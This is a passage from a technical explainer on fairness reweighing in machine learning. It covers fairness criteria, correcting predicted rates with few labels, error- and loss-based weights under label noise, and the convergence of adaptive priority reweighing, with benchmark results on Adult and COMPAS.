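*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared group differences in the output of language models with those in real data. It measured 27 effects for each model, such as the direct effect of belonging to a minority on reported drug use. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were larger than in the data. Others were smaller or had the opposite sign, and no model consistently reduced the effects. A model's predictions therefore may not always exaggerate the recorded gap.

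Theoretical work gives some reasons why groups can fare differently. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that when groups differ in size and variance, standard training can produce a model close to one that has learned only the majority's patterns, and they derive a minimum amount of further training needed to move beyond it. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) use "amplification" differently, comparing the gap in test error between groups when one model serves both with the gap when each group has its own model. Amplification in this sense need not appear in the counts of positive predictions.

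### What each fairness criterion has to count

Demographic parity is the only criterion considered so far that needs only predictions. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, show how to calculate the rates behind several other criteria from three averages in each group: the share predicted positive, the share recorded positive and the share that is both. In group B, these are 20%, 30% and 18%. The true positive rate is therefore 18/30, which can't be calculated from the 20% alone.

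The table also includes the sufficiency criterion, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of an actual positive outcome, whatever their group.

| Criterion | Counts needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Predictions by group | 260 of 500 predicted positive (52%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Equal opportunity | Predictions and recorded labels jointly, among recorded positives | 220 of 250 predicted positive (88%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
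| Equalized odds | Predictions and recorded labels jointly, among recorded positives and recorded negatives | As above, plus 40 of 250 recorded negatives predicted positive (16%) | As above, plus 10 of 350 (2.9%) |
| Sufficiency | Recorded outcomes among people given the same prediction | Recorded positives: 220 of 260 predicted positive (85%), 30 of 240 predicted negative (12.5%) | 90 of 100 (90%), 60 of 400 (15%) |

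Hu and colleagues use different counts for different fairness criteria. For equal opportunity, the first adjustment to the weight of a group's recorded positives is the overall true positive rate divided by the group's own rate, leaving aside the constant α. The overall rate in the running example is 77.5%, so B's positives get 1.29 and A's get 0.88. Simple prediction counts give a larger weight, 1.80, because they also correct for B's lower base rate, which equal opportunity does not require.

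Sufficiency also involves predictions, but it uses them to choose which people to compare, and then compares those people's recorded outcomes. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a health-care algorithm under which Black patients tended to be considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

The sufficiency gap here is the average of two differences between groups, one in how often a positive prediction is right and the other in how often a negative prediction is right. In the running example, these differences are 5.4 and 2.5 points, so the sufficiency gap is only 3.9 points even though the gap in positive predictions is 32 points. A practitioner who wanted sufficiency would have little reason to give B's positives a weight of 1.80.

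The method learns the weights by trial and error instead of calculating them from group counts. Each training example starts with the same probability of selection. The procedure draws a set of examples, trains a model on them, and scores the model with a penalty taken from invariant risk minimisation. The penalty is high if changing the model's final layer would improve its predictions for one of the groups, which suggests that the same internal signal predicts different outcomes in different groups. The procedure then adjusts the probabilities to make selections with a low penalty more likely, and repeats. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so in practice the method keeps some examples and drops the rest.

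Zhao and colleagues tested this on online comments, photographs of celebrities, census data and criminal records, averaging the results over five runs. They also tested a reweighting method designed for demographic parity.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, sufficiency method | Sufficiency gap, standard training | Sufficiency gap, sufficiency method | Sufficiency gap, parity method |
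|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 76.8% | 76.3% | 0.173 | 0.028 | 0.128 |
| CelebA photographs | 95.6% | 95.3% | 0.210 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Census income | 83.1% | 82.7% | 0.160 | 0.036 | 0.230 |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 64.7% | 0.276 | 0.068 | 0.285 |

The sufficiency method greatly reduced the gap on every dataset and lowered accuracy by half a point at most. The parity method widened the gap on the census data and slightly on COMPAS, but narrowed it on the other two datasets. When base rates differ, no model can fully satisfy both criteria, but these results show that a method aimed at one can still bring a model closer to the other.

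### Correcting predicted counts with a few labels

Sometimes a practitioner has predictions for everyone but recorded labels for only a few people. A small labelled sample can then turn the predicted rates into estimates of the base rates. Solving the identity for the base rate gives

base rate = (predicted rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. For A it gives (0.52 − 0.16) / (0.88 − 0.16), or 50%. For B it gives (0.20 − 0.029) / (0.60 − 0.029), or 30%. Putting these rates into the reweighing formula gives the recorded-label weights.

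The correction fails if the practitioner uses one pair of error rates for everyone. Across both groups, the model has a true positive rate of 77.5% and a false positive rate of 8.3%, which give estimated base rates of 63% for A and 17% for B. The gap becomes 46 points, further from the true 20 than the uncorrected 32, and the weight for B's positives rises to 2.37. If the groups had equal error rates, the predicted gap would be smaller than the true one, so the correction widens it, but here the predicted gap was already too wide.

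Published uses of the correction often assume constant error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Correcting for these errors would lower an observed rate of 10% similar pairs to about 8%. According to the paper, this assumes that the same error rates hold across all 65,704 pairs in the full set.

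Small mistakes in the error rates also change the estimated base rate. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows, for COVID-19 antibody tests, that the same number of positive results implies a different true prevalence if the false positive rate changes. In group B, using a false positive rate of 6% instead of 2.9% would lower the estimated base rate from 30% to 26%.

If the labelled people are a random sample of the group, there are simpler and more precise methods. One is to count the labels and ignore the predictions. Another is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the predicted rate for the whole group and adds the average difference between recorded and predicted labels in the sample. For B, this is 20% + 10%, or 30%. The added term is the share of the sample wrongly predicted negative minus the share wrongly predicted positive, so it corrects the net error in the predicted count.

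Suppose B were a very large group with the same rates, and the practitioner had records for 100 randomly chosen members. Counting the labels would estimate the base rate with a standard error of about 4.6 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction would have a standard error of about 5.3 points, because it has to estimate the true positive rate from only about 30 people. Prediction-powered inference would reduce the standard error to 3.6 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labelled sample contains a fixed number of positives and negatives, because the base rate can't be estimated by counting those labels.

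Prediction-powered methods are developing quickly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with ten estimators, including versions for samples drawn separately from different parts of a population and for samples in which some people had a higher, known chance of selection. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to measuring classifier performance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels researchers need to compare two groups. The formulas closely matched simulations with classifiers that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. Those simulations used the same accuracy for everyone, so they don't show how well the formulas work when a classifier makes more errors in one group.

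Differences in error rates are harder to estimate than base rates. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example of two groups with true positive rates of 95% and 90%. The smaller group is 20% of the data, and 20% of each group are positive. A practitioner would need at least 96,000 labelled people to have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within one point.

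Their Bayesian method reduces the number of labels needed by using the model's scores for unlabelled people. It first uses the labelled people to learn how to convert a score, s, into a calibrated probability, with a separate curve for each group:

log-odds of a positive = c + a ln(s) − b ln(1 − s).

The score stays the same if a and b are 1 and c is 0. The method assumes that the groups' curves are related, so when one group has few labels, the other group's labels can help estimate its curve. It then applies the curves to everyone without a label and estimates the error rates from the resulting probabilities. Repeating this for 800 plausible sets of curves shows how uncertain the estimates are.

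On census data, with a logistic regression and 200 labels, the method reduced the average error in estimating the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 15.8 to 4.6 points. But for one model of German credit data, the Bayesian method had a larger average error than labels alone, 1.6 points compared with 0.7. Ji and colleagues also found that the method's uncertainty ranges became too narrow as the number of labels grew, probably because the true curves did not have the assumed shape.

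In one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled people, the Bayesian method's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labelled people, they contained it less than 40% of the time. The method also substantially underestimated the gap, so an auditor would have been confident that the model was fairer than it was.

Their alternative predicts the missing labels separately in each group, using the model's score, its yes-or-no decision and other information such as age or insurance type. Including the score and the decision in a suitable regression keeps the estimates accurate in large samples even if the regression doesn't match the true relationship. They tested it on a model that detects depression from hospital discharge notes, with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Compared with using only the labelled patients,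 it reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%.

This method also requires labelling people chosen at random, either from the whole population or within each group. Many datasets do not meet that condition. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, so its labelled sample would include only people an earlier model or loan officer had approved.

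## Choosing which examples receive each weight

After computing the weights from counts of predicted labels, the practitioner can assign them to examples by either recorded label or predicted label. The recorded label remains the training target in both cases. In the running example, the choice changes the weights of 140 people.

| People whose labels differ | Number | Weight by recorded label | Weight by predicted label |
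|---|---|---|---|
| A, missed positives | 30 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| A, wrongly flagged negatives | 40 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| B, missed positives | 60 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| B, wrongly flagged negatives | 10 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

Assigning the weights by recorded label changes the positive rate from 50% to 34% for A and from 30% to 49% for B, which more than closes the gap. These weights counteract the model's error, because the 60 positives it missed in B now count as 108 people.

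If predicted labels assign the weights, the rates are nearly equal, at 38.5% and 42%. B's rate rises because its 90 recognised positives count as 162 people. Its 60 missed positives count as only 48, so missing them adds less to the loss than it would without weights. Someone who checked only the two rates might still prefer predicted labels.

### Why weights assigned by prediction can cancel out

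The model predicted positive for 100 members of B, and 90 of them have positive records. Weighting all 100 by 1.80 gives 162 positives out of 180, which is still 90%. The share of positives among the 400 predicted negative also stays at 15%. B's overall rate rises only because the people predicted positive now account for 36% of the group's weight instead of 20%.

The same holds in general. A deterministic prediction is a function of features and group, ŷ = h(x, a), so a weight that depends on group and prediction can be written as w(x, a). In the weighted data, the probability of a positive record for people with features x in group a is

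w(x, a) P(x, a, Y=1) / [w(x, a) P(x, a, Y=1) + w(x, a) P(x, a, Y=0)] = P(Y=1 | x, a).

The weight appears in every term and cancels, as long as it is above zero. Now suppose these people have a probability p of a positive record and the model gives them a score of q. Their expected log loss is

w(x, a) × [−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

which is smallest at q = p, whatever the weight. A model flexible enough to fit each score separately, with enough data, therefore learns the same function with or without the weights.

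A weight that depends on the recorded label does not cancel. As in ordinary reweighing, it multiplies the odds of a positive label, by 2.25 in B and 0.52 in A. This raises the weighted share of positives among B's 400 predicted negatives from 15% to 28%. With a cut-off of 50%, a flexible model would accept members of B whose original probability of a positive label was above 31%, but members of A only if theirs was above 66%.

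The cancellation requires the new model's inputs to determine the weight. Suppose neither model has group as an input. Among people with the same features and a positive prediction from the first model, members of B have weight 1.80 and members of A have weight 0.69, so the new score moves towards B's positive rate. Among those with a negative prediction, it moves towards A's. If members of A are positive more often than members of B with the same features, the weights lower the scores of people the first model predicted positive and raise the scores of those it predicted negative.

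### When a limited model responds

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to data from a curve. The model can't fit all the data, and the weights influence where its errors fall. Weights assigned by prediction can therefore change a model that is too simple for its data, but not always in the way the practitioner wants.

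Take an unpenalised logistic regression with a constant for each group. Before weighting, B's scores sum to its 150 recorded positives. Let d be the number of recorded positives among B's predicted positives minus the sum of their scores. The same difference among B's predicted negatives must then be −d. With weights assigned by prediction, the initial push on B's constant is

1.80d − 0.80d = d.

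If the 100 people predicted positive had an average score of 85%, d would be 90 − 85 = 5, and B's constant would start to rise. With an average of 95%, d would be −5 and the constant would start to fall. If the scores were calibrated, d would be 0 and the constant would not start to move. In A, where predicted negatives have the larger weight, the signs are reversed.

Assigning weights by recorded label always pushes B's constant up. Before weighting, the total shortfall in the scores of B's positives equals the total score of its negatives, an amount E. Weighting multiplies the first total by 1.80 and the second by 0.80, so the net upward push is 1.80E − 0.80E = E, which is positive for any model that makes errors.

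Weights assigned by prediction also have a clear effect when the new model is much simpler than the old one. If the new model could give only one score to each group, the weights would raise B's score from 30% to 42% and lower A's from 50% to 38.5%. But the model could no longer separate B's likely positives from its likely negatives.

### Giving more weight to errors

Assigning weights by recorded label gives B's 60 missed positives the same weight as its 90 recognised ones. Basing the weights on disagreement between the prediction and the recorded label can give the missed positives a different weight.

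In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced a method for training data that does not include group membership. They trained a first model briefly, collected the examples it got wrong, and trained a second model with extra weight on those examples. They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the most errors proportionally, rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%.

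The method worked mainly by finding the groups that needed more weight. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified Waterbirds picture with a random one from the same combination of bird and background, worst-group accuracy was still 86%. A practitioner who knows everyone's group can weight those combinations directly. The method also needs some group labels for tuning. When the researchers tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%.

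Error-based weights are riskier for lending than for classifying pictures of birds, because a picture usually has one right label, while borrowers with the same features may or may not repay. Suppose misclassified examples get a weight of 6. Among people the first model rejected, the errors are those who repaid, so the weights multiply the odds of repayment by 6. Among people it accepted, the errors are those who defaulted, so the weights divide the odds by 6. Someone with a 20% chance of repaying then gets a new score of 60%, and someone with an 80% chance gets 40%. A flexible second model would reverse both sensible decisions.

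Adding weight only to missed positives would leave the second person at 80%. It would still distort the ranking, because someone with a 40% chance would rise to 80% while someone with a 55% chance stayed at 55%.

Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, use the size of each example's loss instead of a yes-or-no error. Within each group, the weight of an example with loss ℓᵢ is

wᵢ = max((ℓᵢ − λ) / 2α, 0).

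The threshold λ makes each group's weights add up to the same total, and examples with losses below λ get no weight. A larger α spreads the weight more evenly. For example, with λ = 0.5 and α = 1, a positive example with a score of 20% has a log loss of 1.61 and a weight of 0.55, while one with a score of 90% has a loss of 0.11 and a weight of zero. The method alternates between computing weights and retraining until the weights settle.

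On census data, with logistic regression and five random splits, the method reduced the gap in true positive rates from 14.6 to 1.7 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%. The gap in positive predictions barely changed, from 18.4 to 17.1 points, so the method came much closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity. On COMPAS, the gaps in positive predictions, true positive rates and true negative rates each fell from at least 17 points to less than 2.

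Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, base each weight on the score the model gives to the recorded label, s, and the highest score it gives to any label, m. The two are equal when the prediction matches the record. The weight is

σ(αs − m) + σ(m − βs) + exp(−(δs − m)² / 2),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second term is larger when the model confidently disagrees with the record. The method adjusts α, β and δ during training, using separate validation examples.

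This formula gives missed positives more weight than other positives only for some parameter values. If α, β and δ are all 1, a positive with a score of 20% gets a total weight of 1.84, and one with a score of 80% gets 2.00. If α is 10, β is 2 and δ is 6, the weights are 2.29 and 1.31.

On census data, the method narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 5.2 to 2.5 points. The model found a slightly smaller share of all high earners, so the true positive rate for men must have fallen. The gap in positive predictions narrowed only from 17.1 to 16.3 points. Moturu and colleagues also offer a proof that the method can reduce gaps in error rates, but the proof assumes that the weights improve the disadvantaged group's error rates at least as much as the other group's. A practitioner would have to measure the rates to check this assumption.

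### When the error is in the record

A large loss can mean that either the model or the record is wrong. Suppose 20 of B's 60 missed positives are actually negatives recorded as positive by clerical error. These 20 make up 13% of B's recorded positives but a third of its missed positives. Giving extra weight to missed positives would therefore concentrate training on bad records.

Label noise can have a severe effect when one group is small. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) considers a first model that relies on a shortcut, such as the background of a picture. The model misclassifies majority examples, where the shortcut works, with a small probability ε, and minority examples with probability 1 − ε. If the minority is 5% of the data and ε is 1%, then by Bayes' theorem 84% of the misclassified examples come from the minority. If 10% of all labels are then flipped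 at random, the minority's share falls to 30%, and 64% of the apparent errors are majority examples with wrong labels.

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) measures how much label noise harms two methods that use errors to retrain a network's last layer. RAD adds weight to examples that a heavily penalised model gets wrong. SELF retrains on the misclassified examples with the highest losses. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as the share of flipped retraining labels increases.

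| Method | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from known groups | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD after label correction | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

SELF fails first because the examples with the highest losses are the most likely to have wrong labels. The damage varied by dataset. On coloured handwritten digits, both methods stayed above 88% even with 30% of labels flipped.

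The correction in the last row replaces each label with the majority label among the examples that the network represents most similarly. It worked well here, but the network was first trained on clean labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found much smaller gains when wrong labels affected all of training. Results were worse still when the wrong labels were concentrated in minority groups, where an example's neighbours may have wrong labels too.

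Their alternative uses a small reference set with checked labels and known groups. It gives more weight to training examples whose features fit well with reference examples of the same class, and does not use the loss. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a carefully labelled set to learn weights. On Waterbirds, its method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero.

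Loss-based weights can sometimes work despite wrong labels. Chai and Wang report that the accuracy and fairness of their method changed less than those of other methods as they added label errors. This may be because a logistic regression cannot memorise individual labels and α keeps the weight from concentrating on a few examples.

Disagreement can also help a practitioner find bad records before training. In an image experiment with half the labels wrong, Moturu and colleagues found that the 25 examples with the largest values of the disagreement term all had wrong labels.

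### Large networks that fit their training data

Even weights that depend on the recorded label can lose their effect in a large neural network. Such a network can give every training example a score close to 100% for its recorded label. The losses are then close to zero, so multiplying them by different weights changes little.

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, most of the weighted networks put about the same share of test pictures in the dog class as an unweighted network did. The effect also faded when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could still fit every label.

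Their explanation comes from linear models. If the two classes can be separated perfectly, continued training moves the model's boundary towards the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later developed a formal theory of the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

The effect can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the results under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to stabilise. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs.

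Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that weighting helps a network learn rare classes earlier in training. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned both distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, but weighting removes the delay for rare classes.

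Stopping early therefore preserves some of the weights' effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients, can do the same, but the size of the effect then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the penalty restored some of the effect in a two-class image task, but not when the classes were imbalanced. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, also preserved some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples changed the predictions even when weighting did not, so resampling may be better for a network that will train for a long time.

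Retraining only the last layer often leaves too few parameters to fit every label. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this case but may need to be stronger than the class frequencies suggest. For squared loss and normally distributed features, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two classes' error rates is

r + (r − 1) × k / (2π − k),

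where π is the rarer class's share of the data, r is the ratio of the common class to the rare one, and k is the number of features per training example. With a 20% minority class and one feature for every five examples, the weight is 7, compared with the usual 4. If k is 2π or more, no weight equalises the error rates.

Fairness datasets often have few features and uncertain outcomes, so the effect of weights is less likely to fade. That may be why reweighing still affected the small neural network in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, where each label was partly random.

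If a network fits every training label, its predictions on those examples equal the recorded labels. Prediction-based weights then become ordinary reweighing weights, and no errors are left to give extra weight. Liu and colleagues avoid this by stopping the first model early. Another solution is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so the predictions show the errors a model makes on people it was not trained on.

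## Updating the weights from predictions during training

Retraining with prediction-based weights changes the predictions that the weights came from. Adaptive reweighting therefore counts the new predictions and updates the weights after each retraining. Adaptive priority reweighing, from Hu and colleagues, is the version closest to the original reweighing formula.

### One round of the method

The practitioner trains a first classifier with equal weights and gives each of the four cells a multiplier of 1. Each round then has four steps:

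1. Measure how far each person's score is from the 50% cut-off.
2. Count the predictions by group. Multiply each cell's multiplier by the expected share of predictions divided by the observed share, with the constant α in the top and bottom of the fraction.
3. Give each example the multiplier for its group and recorded label, then move weight within each cell towards examples with scores near the cut-off.
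4. Retrain the classifier with these weights.

In the running example, with α at 0, the first update gives A's positives a weight of 0.69 and B's a weight of 1.80, the same weights already computed from predictions. Suppose the retrained model then predicts positive for 45% of A and 40% of B. The second update multiplies the weight of A's positives by 0.94 and that of B's by 1.06, bringing them to 0.65 and 1.91.

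Step 3 assigns the weights by recorded label. Assigning them by predicted label, as Hu and colleagues' prose suggests but their definitions do not, could make the loop run forever. With a flexible model, those weights cancel and the predictions stay the same. The weight of B's predicted positives would then grow by a factor of 1.80 every round, reaching 19 after five rounds and 357 after ten, without changing the gap.

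The "priority" in the name refers to the second half of step 3. Each example's share of its cell's weight is proportional to exp(−η × distance), where distance is how far its score is from 50% and η sets how strongly the weighting favors scores near 50%. With η at 1.2, an example with a score of 50% gets 1.7 times the weight of one with a score of 95%. The cell's total weight stays the same. Hu and colleagues reason that people near the cut-off are the most likely to end up on the wrong side of it in new data, so a model that fits them well should stay fair on people it was not trained on.

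This preference treats right and wrong predictions alike: a recorded positive with a score of 5% gets as little weight as one with a score of 95%. The method therefore avoids putting extra weight on confident errors, where the recorded label may be wrong instead of the prediction. For a flexible model, the preference has little effect of its own. Because it depends only on the score, it multiplies the weights of positives and negatives by a constant ratio among people in a group with the same features. This amounts to one more shift for the whole group, which later rounds would correct.

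### Counting correct predictions

Hu and colleagues' equalized-odds version applies the equal-opportunity adjustment described earlier to negatives as well as positives. For each recorded class, it divides the share predicted correctly overall by the share predicted correctly in the group.

| Cell | Predicted correctly | Share correct | Overall share for the class | First update | Update from simple prediction counts |
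|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 220 of 250 | 88% | 77.5% | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| A, negative | 210 of 250 | 84% | 91.7% | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| B, positive | 90 of 150 | 60% | 77.5% | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| B, negative | 340 of 350 | 97.1% | 91.7% | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Both sets of updates raise B's scores relative to A's.

The equalized-odds version works poorly when a model is less accurate for one group in both classes. If the model classified a smaller share of B's positives and B's negatives correctly than of A's, the update would raise both of B's weights. A higher weight on positives pushes B's scores up and a higher weight on negatives pushes them down, so much of the effect would cancel. The rest would make the model fit B better and A worse, which is possible only if the model is too limited to fit both groups well at once.

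### Where the updates stop

A multiplier stops changing when the top and bottom of its fraction are equal. The multipliers for all four cells stop changing only when both groups have the same rate of positive predictions. Adding α to both parts of the fraction doesn't affect this condition, and neither do the base rates. In the running example, the updates would continue until A and B had equal predicted positive rates, despite the 20-point difference in their records, so they would change even a perfect classifier.

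The equalized-odds version stops when both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A perfect classifier meets that condition, so the updates would not change it.

Prediction rates are equal whether the model accepts 20% of both groups or 50% of both, so a lender with a fixed number of loans would also need to check the total number of acceptances.

The same loop would never stop if it counted recorded labels. Those counts never change, so the weight of B's positives would rise from 1.33 to 1.78 and then 2.37, and keep growing even after the model's predictions had become equal. The weights would also keep growing for a network that fits every training label, because its predictions match the recorded labels.

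### When the correction overshoots

A simple model of the loop helps to show whether it will reach the stopping point. Measure the gap between the groups as the difference in the log-odds of their predicted positive rates:

g = logit(0.52) − logit(0.20) = 1.47.

Suppose that, as in the logistic regression described earlier, weights by recorded label move everyone in a group by the same amount in log-odds. With α at 0, an update moves group a by

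logit(overall predicted rate) − logit(predicted rate in a).

The overall rate is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we compare them. The update therefore raises B's scores relative to A's by exactly g.

The effect on the gap depends on how many people cross the cut-off. Let k be the change in the log-odds of a group's predicted rate when its scores shift by one unit. After one round, the gap is

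g − kg = (1 − k)g.

| Response, k | Start | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 1.47 | −0.73 | 0.37 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 1.47 | −2.20 | 3.30 | −4.95 | 7.42 |

The gap shrinks towards zero when k is between 0 and 2. If k is below 1, the gap shrinks steadily. If k is between 1 and 2, the gap shrinks while the advantage switches groups each round. If k is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the one before. A gap of 4.95 could mean that the model accepts 92% of one group and 8% of the other.

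The value of k depends on how spread out the scores are. If a group's scores in log-odds follow a logistic distribution with scale s, which resembles a normal distribution, then the log-odds of its predicted rate are its average score divided by s, so k = 1/s. When scores are bunched together, a small shift moves many people across the cut-off, and k is large. For example, k exceeds 2 when the standard deviation of the scores is below about 0.9, as when about 70% of a group's scores lie between 29% and 71%.

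Overshooting is therefore more likely when the outcome is hard to predict, because few people have scores near 0% or 100%. This may explain why Hu and colleagues' results were more sensitive to the settings on COMPAS, where the models are right about 68% of the time, than on the census data.

An extreme case is the company whose model scored every woman 49% and every man 51%, and so hired only the men. Suppose it had 500 applicants of each sex and set α to 10,000. After the first update, the second model hires all the women and none of the men. The second update exactly undoes the first, so the cycle repeats.

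The response also determines the final weights. The loop has to shift the groups relative to each other by g/k in total. When k is 0.5, the shift is 2.93, and the ratio of positive to negative weights would end up 19 times as high in B as in A. When k is 1.5, the shift is 0.98, and the ratio would end up only 2.7 times as high. The final weights are therefore not a reliable measure of how biased the original model was.

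This all assumes that the practitioner retrains the model fully after each update. With brief training, the predictions lag behind the weights. Suppose k is 1 and each round moves the gap only halfway to the value it would reach with full retraining. The gap would go from 1.47 to 0.73, then to 0, then to −0.37, whereas full retraining would close it in one round.

### The damping constant

The constant α protects nearly empty cells and also makes every update smaller. The table shows the relative shift from the first update in the running example.

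| α | Relative shift | Share of the undamped shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 18% |

The condition for convergence now applies to k multiplied by the share in the last column. With k at 2.5, the undamped loop diverges, but an α of 100,000 reduces the product to about 1.7, so the gap shrinks. Too much damping slows the loop. With k at 0.5 and α at 1,000,000, halving the gap would take seven or eight rounds.

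In a large dataset, α values in Hu and colleagues' stated range of 0 to 10,000 barely slow the updates, which may be why they found that α usually had little effect. On their synthetic dataset of 70,000 people, an α of 400 million gave the best result on demographic parity. That is like adding about 5,700 people to each cell, enough to slow the updates substantially.

### Benchmark results

Hu and colleagues compared their method with fixed and adaptive alternatives. Label bias correction, from Jiang and Nachum, also updates weights from the model's rates of positive prediction. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) changes how often each cell appears in the small batches of training examples. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult census data and race in COMPAS. The first table gives the demographic parity results on test data, with gaps in percentage points.

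| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted logistic regression | 84.50% | 16.33 | 68.58% | 20.45 |
| Reweighing | 83.41% | 8.04 | 68.55% | 15.77 |
| FairBatch | 82.33% | 1.18 | 68.13% | 2.63 |
| Label bias correction | 82.35% | 1.01 | 68.74% | 1.27 |
| Adaptive priority reweighing | 82.31% | 0.14 | 68.50% | 1.15 |

Reweighing halved the gap on Adult, while all three adaptive methods nearly removed it. The adaptive methods lost about 2 points of accuracy on Adult and less than half a point on COMPAS. Results differed much less among the adaptive methods than between fixed and adaptive weights. On the synthetic dataset, the gap was 0.06 points with label bias correction and 0.09 with adaptive priority reweighing.

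The second table shows the gap in true positive rates when the adaptive methods aimed at equal opportunity.

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted logistic regression | 84.50% | 9.13 | 68.58% | 23.92 |
| Reweighing | 83.41% | 15.01 | 68.55% | 15.70 |
| FairBatch | 83.91% | 2.18 | 66.13% | 4.23 |
| Label bias correction | 84.35% | 1.19 | 68.58% | 2.81 |
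| Adaptive priority reweighing | 84.34% | 0.08 | 68.34% | 0.06 |

Reweighing widened this gap on Adult from 9.13 to 15.01 points. Roh and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments, where they measured each group's distance from the overall rate. Reweighing reduced the largest distance in positive prediction rates from 12.5 to 5.2 points but increased the largest distance in true positive rates from 5.4 to 13.4. Reweighing compensates for women's lower base rate as well as for the model's errors, so it may have pushed women's true positive rate well past men's.

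The adaptive methods can avoid this side effect when they target equal opportunity, but they may have the same side effect or a larger one when they target demographic parity. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Roh and colleagues report true positive rates for the models they trained for demographic parity, so a practitioner would have to measure those rates.

Equalized odds was harder to achieve on Adult. Adaptive priority reweighing cut the larger of the two error-rate gaps from 9.13 to 0.87 points, but accuracy fell to 81.49%. Label bias correction left a gap of 3.69 points, with accuracy of 84.30%. With more accurate models based on boosted trees, adaptive priority reweighing reduced gaps of 8 or 9 points to less than 1 and lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.5 points. On COMPAS, the logistic regression's gap fell from 23.92 to 0.99 points, and accuracy rose slightly, to 68.99%.

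Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network to recognise gender from pictures of faces, with race as the protected attribute. Label bias correction reduced the equalized-odds gap from 9.12 points to 6.03, and adaptive priority reweighing reduced it to 5.88. The difference between the two methods was well within the variation between runs.

### Do the gains carry over to new people?

Hu and colleagues designed the boundary preference to keep gaps small on new data, and they compared training and test gaps on Adult.

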